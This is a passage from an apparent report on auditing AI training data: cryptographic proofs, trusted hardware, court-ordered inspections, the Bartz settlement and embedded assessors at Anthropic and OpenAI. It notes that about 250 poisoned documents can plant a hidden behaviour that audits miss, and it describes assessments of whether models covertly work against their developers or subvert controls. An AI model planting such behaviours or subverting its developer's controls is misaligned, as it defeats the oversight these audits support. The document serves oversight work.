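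The method's most serious limit is that it can miss small additions of data. Choi and colleagues state that it would not detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and so cannot yet find copyright violations or implanted hidden behaviours. The smallest addition they tested was 5% of a segment, or roughly 25 million tokens. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour. If each were 1,000 tokens long, they would total about 250,000 tokens, a hundredth of the smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested. The method is therefore better suited to checking a claim about the bulk of the data, such as its mix of languages, than a claim that the developer excluded every document of some kind.

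The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the developer cannot fix that data in advance. Many developers now use reinforcement learning in the last stages of training, so the auditor would need other evidence for those stages.

Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal, since nobody has proved that they catch every possible forgery. Shavit thinks auditors have one advantage because the developer must commit to the transcript without knowing all the tests. Auditors could keep some tests secret, as international nuclear inspectors do.

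### Checking secret data on a neutral cluster

In the original method, the developer hands over the data, code and weights, which few companies would agree to. Shavit proposes a neutral cluster, a set of computers that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world.

The developer first gives the auditor only hashes of the transcript. Later, the developer loads the real data, code and checkpoints onto the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, runs the tests and reports whether the transcript passed. The auditor never sees any of the documents. The cluster can also run agreed programs on the data, such as a search for code that exploits security flaws, and report only the result.

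This would solve much of the confidentiality problem, but both sides would have to trust that the cluster leaks nothing and reports accurate results. Its hardware must also be similar enough to the developer's to re-run segments, which could be hard if the developer designs its own chips. The developer must store every checkpoint until the audit, and each may take up terabytes. Shavit argues that companies would accept an extra cost of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, so auditors should use the cheapest tests that work.

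Choi and colleagues suggest a variation for auditors without suitable hardware. The developer re-runs a chosen segment on its own computers, saving checkpoints more often, and the auditor repeats the tests on these checkpoints until the remaining pieces are small enough to re-run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof cryptographically shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the statement would be that running a given training program on the data with a given root produces the weights with a given hash. The auditor would not need the data or have to allow for differences between chips. The proof would fail if even one document were added or left out.

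The prover writes the training computation as a very large set of equations in whole numbers. Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each entry in the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets the auditor check such a sum without adding it up. In each round, the auditor sends a random number, and the prover's reply halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a prover with a false total would almost certainly give an inconsistent reply. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

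Preparing the proof takes a lot of computation and memory. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are built for quick, low-precision arithmetic, whereas many proofs need exact calculations with numbers up to 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion parameters allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the work fitted on one processor only because the prover handled the layers one at a time.

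*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system for verifiable fine-tuning. The developer publishes hashes of the starting model and the training rules, and the root of a hash tree in which each entry covers one training example and its source, licence and processing history. For each training step, the developer proves that the examples came from the tree and that the update followed the rules. The system then merges these proofs into a single proof of about four megabytes, which a laptop can check in under 200 milliseconds.

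Each training step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds to prove. At 16.8 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. When Akgül and colleagues changed the learning rate without declaring it, the proof failed, as it should. The approximations needed for the proof made the model slightly worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising by 2% to 3%.

These results are hard to compare with others because Akgül and colleagues do not name the model they fine-tuned or give its size. The system also proves changes only to adapters, the small sets of added weights that LoRA trains, so the proof gives no information about the pretraining data.

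### The largest models so far

The largest model with a proof of fine-tuning listed in Xia and colleagues' survey has 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the proof system, now called VeriLoRA, which also proves only changes to adapters. One of the survey's three writers worked on VeriLoRA, but the three measured its costs again for the survey.

Systems that prove an update to every weight have handled much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several, including Kaizen and ZKAudit, both tested on image classifiers.

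| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Training | 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | Training | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | Adapter fine-tuning | Not given | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| VeriLoRA | Adapter fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per step, for models from 3 billion parameters up |
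| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on a text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

zkLLMPoT does not prove which data trained a model, although its full title refers to a "proof of training". Liang and colleagues left out the training steps because proving them would take too long.

Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one processor, which a developer might accept for an important fine-tuning run. If pretraining had the same overhead, proving a three-month run would take 250 years on the same number of chips. Pretraining also changes every weight, so the real overhead could be higher. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are a realistic option for some fine-tuning data but not for the pretraining corpus of a large model.

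*Training Witnesses* (2026) instead has the developer keep a record that links each training step to the next, and an auditor checks steps with a chosen probability. It also limits the length of the training program, because a developer could otherwise store information in the code, which a commitment to the dataset alone would not cover.

### Hardware that signs a record

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs a program in isolation. The processor can then use a secret key to sign a statement identifying the program. For a training run, the statement could include the root of the dataset and the hashes of the training code and the final weights.

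Trusted hardware is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the processor does the ordinary calculation and only adds a signature. But as Xia and colleagues point out, the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected area. Akgül and colleagues ran part of their system in a protected area, including the program that chooses the training examples, which added 3% to 6% to the training time. The numerical work ran outside the protected area and was covered by a zero-knowledge proof, so this figure does not estimate the overhead of a whole training run on trusted hardware.

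Shavit proposes that a chip's built-in software copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory at random moments, then compute a hash of the copy and sign it. An inspector who found the hash could ask the developer to account for it with a training transcript. This would help expose a developer who disclosed a harmless training run but kept another one secret.

An inspector would need to check only a sample of chips. Shavit estimates that for a company with 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, inspecting about 770 a year would give a 90% chance of finding one used in a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. This assumes that each chip records a hash once every ten days on average.

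The plan's main weakness is that developers have unlimited physical access to their chips, and someone with that access can defeat a chip's protections. Shavit responds that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could see, especially if the maker adds tamper-evident packaging. The plan also needs a reliable list of who owns which chips. Many chips already sold lack the necessary features, so the plan would take years to cover most of the computing power in use.

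### What a perfect proof would leave open

If a developer could prove beyond doubt that the data with a certain root produced the weights with a certain hash, an auditor would know that the developer had not switched the corpus. An auditor with the released weights could hash them to confirm that they match. For a model that people can use only through a website, the developer would also have to prove that each answer came from those weights.

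The proof would still not show what is in the data. A corpus with 100,000 documents about biological weapons has a root just as a clean corpus does, and a proof of training works equally well for both. Signed metadata has the same limitation.

When Akgül and colleagues tested their fine-tuning system, the developer could use at most 600 medical examples in each pass through the data, and the proof confirmed that the limit held. But the proof counts the labels stored with the examples, so a patient's record labelled "general" would have counted towards the general limit of 12,000, and the proof would still have been valid.

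### Running the filter inside the proof

The developer can narrow this gap by including the filter in the computation it proves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKAudit, which already has a suitable design. The developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights. The auditor then chooses a function to run on the data, and the developer proves that the result is correct without revealing the documents.

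For a claim about dangerous biology, the process could work as follows.

1. The developer publishes the root of the training data, and hashes of the keyword list and the classifier.
2. The developer runs the filter on every document and proves that none has both two listed terms and a classifier score above 0.01.
3. The developer proves that training used only documents under that same root.

The proof would be much stronger evidence than a random sample because it covers every document. It would also rule out cases where a configuration file names a filter that never ran.

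The remaining uncertainty would concern the filter itself, whose recall the auditor would still have to measure separately.

Computing time is again an obstacle. Running a classifier on a document is a form of inference, which takes less computation to prove than training does. Xia and colleagues list a reported proving speed of 174 tokens a minute for a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. If proofs for a classifier of that size ran at the same speed, one million tokens would take four days on one machine. The fastest system on their list, which a company describes in a blog post, handles 53 tokens a second. Even at that speed, 10 trillion tokens would take one processor about 6,000 years.

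A keyword search, like the first stage of the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, would clear most documents before the classifier ran. The developer would still have to prove that it ran the search correctly, but this should take less computation than proving a neural network's output for every document. For a pretraining corpus, running the filter on a neutral cluster that checks the documents against the published root would be more practical. The public would have to trust the cluster, but the filter would run at close to its normal speed.

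Neither method would show whether the filter makes the model safer. In the bad-advice experiment by Paulo and colleagues, for example, removing the examples that a classifier rated most harmful did not measurably help, and proving that they had been removed would not have changed that result.

Evidence about safety has to come from the model's behaviour, and zkLLMPoT could help provide it. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit it. The developer then proves the model's score on that text. If a proof of training and a proof of the score referred to the same weights, the auditor would know that the model tested was the one trained on the verified data. The scores are simple measures, such as how probable the model finds a given refusal, and are weak evidence of how it would behave in a long conversation.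 Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately, using artificial inputs, and did not time a complete audit. They warn against treating such a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or of where its data came from.

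## Inspection of training data by courts and embedded assessors

Outsiders have already examined training data at leading developers without cryptographic proof. A judge can order a developer to show its data to the people suing it. A developer can also sign a contract with an outside organisation that sets out what the organisation's staff may see.

### The locked room in San Francisco

The first outsiders to see OpenAI's training data were representatives of Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors suing the company over copyright. Futurism reports that the representatives could view the data only in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection. A magistrate judge adopted these rules in 2024, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

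The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, got a similar arrangement. The most detailed account of it is the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026), in which the Times and other news organisations ask the court to penalise OpenAI. The memorandum gives only their side of the dispute, and the public version has many passages blacked out.

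In February 2024, the Times asked for documents about the use of its articles in training and fine-tuning, and for a complete list of the items in the training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the pretraining data for ChatGPT's models "that it locates after a reasonable search". The offer left out fine-tuning data, and its completeness depended on OpenAI's own search. The plaintiffs could show that an article was in the data they saw, but if an article was missing from that data, they couldn't rule out that OpenAI had used it.

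At a hearing that September, OpenAI told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. She ordered the company to set up a single room in San Francisco, which the parties called a sandbox, with laptops that OpenAI supplied. The plaintiffs' lawyers and hired experts travelled there to search several hundred terabytes of text. They could run their own programs, but OpenAI had to install any software they needed.

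The plaintiffs counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI had shut down searches in progress. OpenAI blamed badly formed searches that had overloaded its file system.

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that the company had provided. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers called the loss accidental and put it at a week's worth of results. *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (Mealey's, 2024) reports that the two sides argued over whether the company had deleted the data or only reformatted it so that the plaintiffs could run the searches again. Either way, an auditor whose only copy of the results is on the developer's machines can lose them even if the developer acts in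 good faith. The plaintiffs then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

### What the inspection made public

The main public finding came in November 2024, when the news organisations reported that they had found millions of their works in the data. They said they did not know how many more they had missed.

They also wanted OpenAI to admit which of their works it had used to train each family of GPT models. A formal admission is binding in the case, so it would have tied the works to the models without any technical test. OpenAI objected that the plaintiffs had listed nearly 20 million works and were in effect making almost 500 million separate requests.

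The plaintiffs now allege that OpenAI could search its data all along. Vincent Monaco testified on the company's behalf for a second time in April 2026, after the judge found that he had been poorly prepared for the first session. According to the plaintiffs, his testimony showed that staff on OpenAI's internal Project Giraffe had built tools to search the training datasets for the plaintiffs' content. OpenAI had told the court in 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not do what the plaintiffs were asking for. The public can't judge who is right, because much of the testimony about what the tools did is blacked out. Still, the dispute suggests that an auditor should first ask which searches the developer has already run.

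Much of what the experts learned will probably stay secret. Courts issue protective orders, which limit who may see confidential evidence and how they may use it. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order that required OpenAI to produce a training dataset but sealed its size and technical specifications. An expert who noticed a safety problem in such a dataset might not be free to tell a regulator or another researcher.

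### The data terms of the Bartz settlement

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The Association of American Publishers reports that claims covered 92.77% of the eligible works.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) pays authors and publishers according to a list that gives each book's title, author, publisher, ISBN and copyright registration. The authors' lawyers drafted the list, Anthropic could propose changes, and the court would settle any disagreement. Anthropic owed a further $3,000 for each work on the list beyond 500,000, so the two sides had opposite reasons to check the count. Most public documentation of training data is checked less strictly than this.

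The final list covers 482,460 books, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Publishers Weekly reports that it leaves out many of the files Anthropic downloaded because they were duplicates, were not books, or had no copyright registration. The settlement's administrator makes the list searchable but does not publish it, so people outside the case can look up individual books but cannot easily analyse the whole collection.

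The quality of the records also affected who was paid, so bad provenance records can protect a developer from claims. Judge William Alsup had declined to include a third collection, Books3, because its poor metadata made titles and authors too hard to identify.

Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. It may keep its own scans of the same books, and any files it has another legal duty to preserve. Anthropic destroys the files itself and certifies in writing to the authors' lawyers that it has done so. The clause does not give them a right to inspect the company's systems. A false certificate would be a serious legal risk for Anthropic, but someone would first have to discover that it was false.

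In the same agreement, Anthropic states that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training corpus of any of its commercially released language models. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from one of the firms representing the authors, lists this statement among the settlement's main terms. The exclusion claim is unusually precise because it names the sources, but it is also narrow. A novel in those collections could still have entered the corpus from a scanned copy, and the claim does not cover models that Anthropic never released.

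Destroying the files could make the claim harder to check, since an auditor would need something to compare with the corpus. Keeping hashes of the files and their extracted text would have let an auditor search for exact copies without the books themselves.

### METR at Anthropic

In a lawsuit, a court examines what a developer did, often years earlier, whereas an embedded assessor works inside the company while it is building models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such assessors "employee-like access".

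Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that this access had begun for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that METR publishes its own results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

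Training data may be within METR's scope, but the public commitment is not specific. Amodei's pledge includes helping to assess "training pipelines and processes", which would naturally cover how Anthropic selects and filters documents, but he does not promise that METR can search the corpus. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material it can't share publicly, so METR might examine the data without being able to publish much about it.

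METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence redaction can remove. The report covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not what is in its training data. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If a report on a data filter were redacted in the same way, readers might learn that METR was satisfied without learning the filter's threshold or recall.

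### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's statement that access can include "training and evaluation data", depending on what each assessment needs. The table shows how far this applies to each assessor.

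| Assessor | Task | Material from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions | "Relevant training data", checkpoints and records of changes to training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records of the model's attempts at tasks |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
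| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The models' internal activity |

Apollo's work is the closest to a safety audit of training data. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. One of the four claims it will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls. With the data, the checkpoints and computing power for its own tests, the team could investigate whether particular data changed a model's behaviour, which the inspection in the Times case did not address.

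The terms still limit what the public will learn. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its six-week pilot in more detail. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version of the report. Transluce's list of what it can examine does not include the pretraining corpus, and Transluce states that its access is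 not "employee-like".

### Independence and completeness

Plaintiffs have a strong incentive to search thoroughly, and a judge can compel a reluctant developer to answer them. Assessors depend on the developer's consent. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and had to approve the staff Transluce sent. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. METR takes none for its risk assessments either, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies have given METR access and tokens for running their models.

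*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR could reduce this problem by assigning different staff to the work. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, is harder to answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that companies in an earlier METR pilot could withdraw without public notice.

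Neither route gives a complete view of the data. The plaintiffs in the Times case could search very large datasets, but they were looking for their own articles and had no reason to search for biological-threat text. Assessors can ask about safety, but they can't tell from a selection of "relevant" data what is missing from the rest of the corpus.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. It recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, those agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. An audit of the training corpus is not among these first priorities, though data could come up under alignment.

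### Reasons for limiting access

Developers' privacy argument is strongest when the data includes users' conversations. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI objected that an order to preserve chat logs threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. Mondaq reports that Judge Sidney Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but found them adequately protected by the use of a sample of 20 million conversations instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. That dispute concerned ChatGPT's output, but OpenAI also trains on user data from ChatGPT, so an auditor of its training data could face the same objection.

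Redacting data to protect privacy can make it useless as evidence. OpenAI first produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, made with an AI tool, and Judge Wang called the result "unusable". An auditor should therefore test a redaction method on a small sample before accepting it for the whole dataset.

Like xAI in its California lawsuit, OpenAI has cited trade secrets. In a Canadian case brought by news publishers, it said that competitors could reverse-engineer its practices from details of its web crawling and training systems, according to Canadian Lawyer. The publishers did not completely oppose sealing these details, but asked the court to make OpenAI prove that sealing was necessary. An auditor could reasonably take the same position, since the risk of publishing evidence does not justify withholding it from an auditor.

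One reason to control outsiders' access to training data is that a stolen corpus could expose private information and commercial secrets. GovAI argues that assessors who work inside a company can have deeper access under stronger security controls. Critics of OpenAI's programme object to other restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can't see the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.
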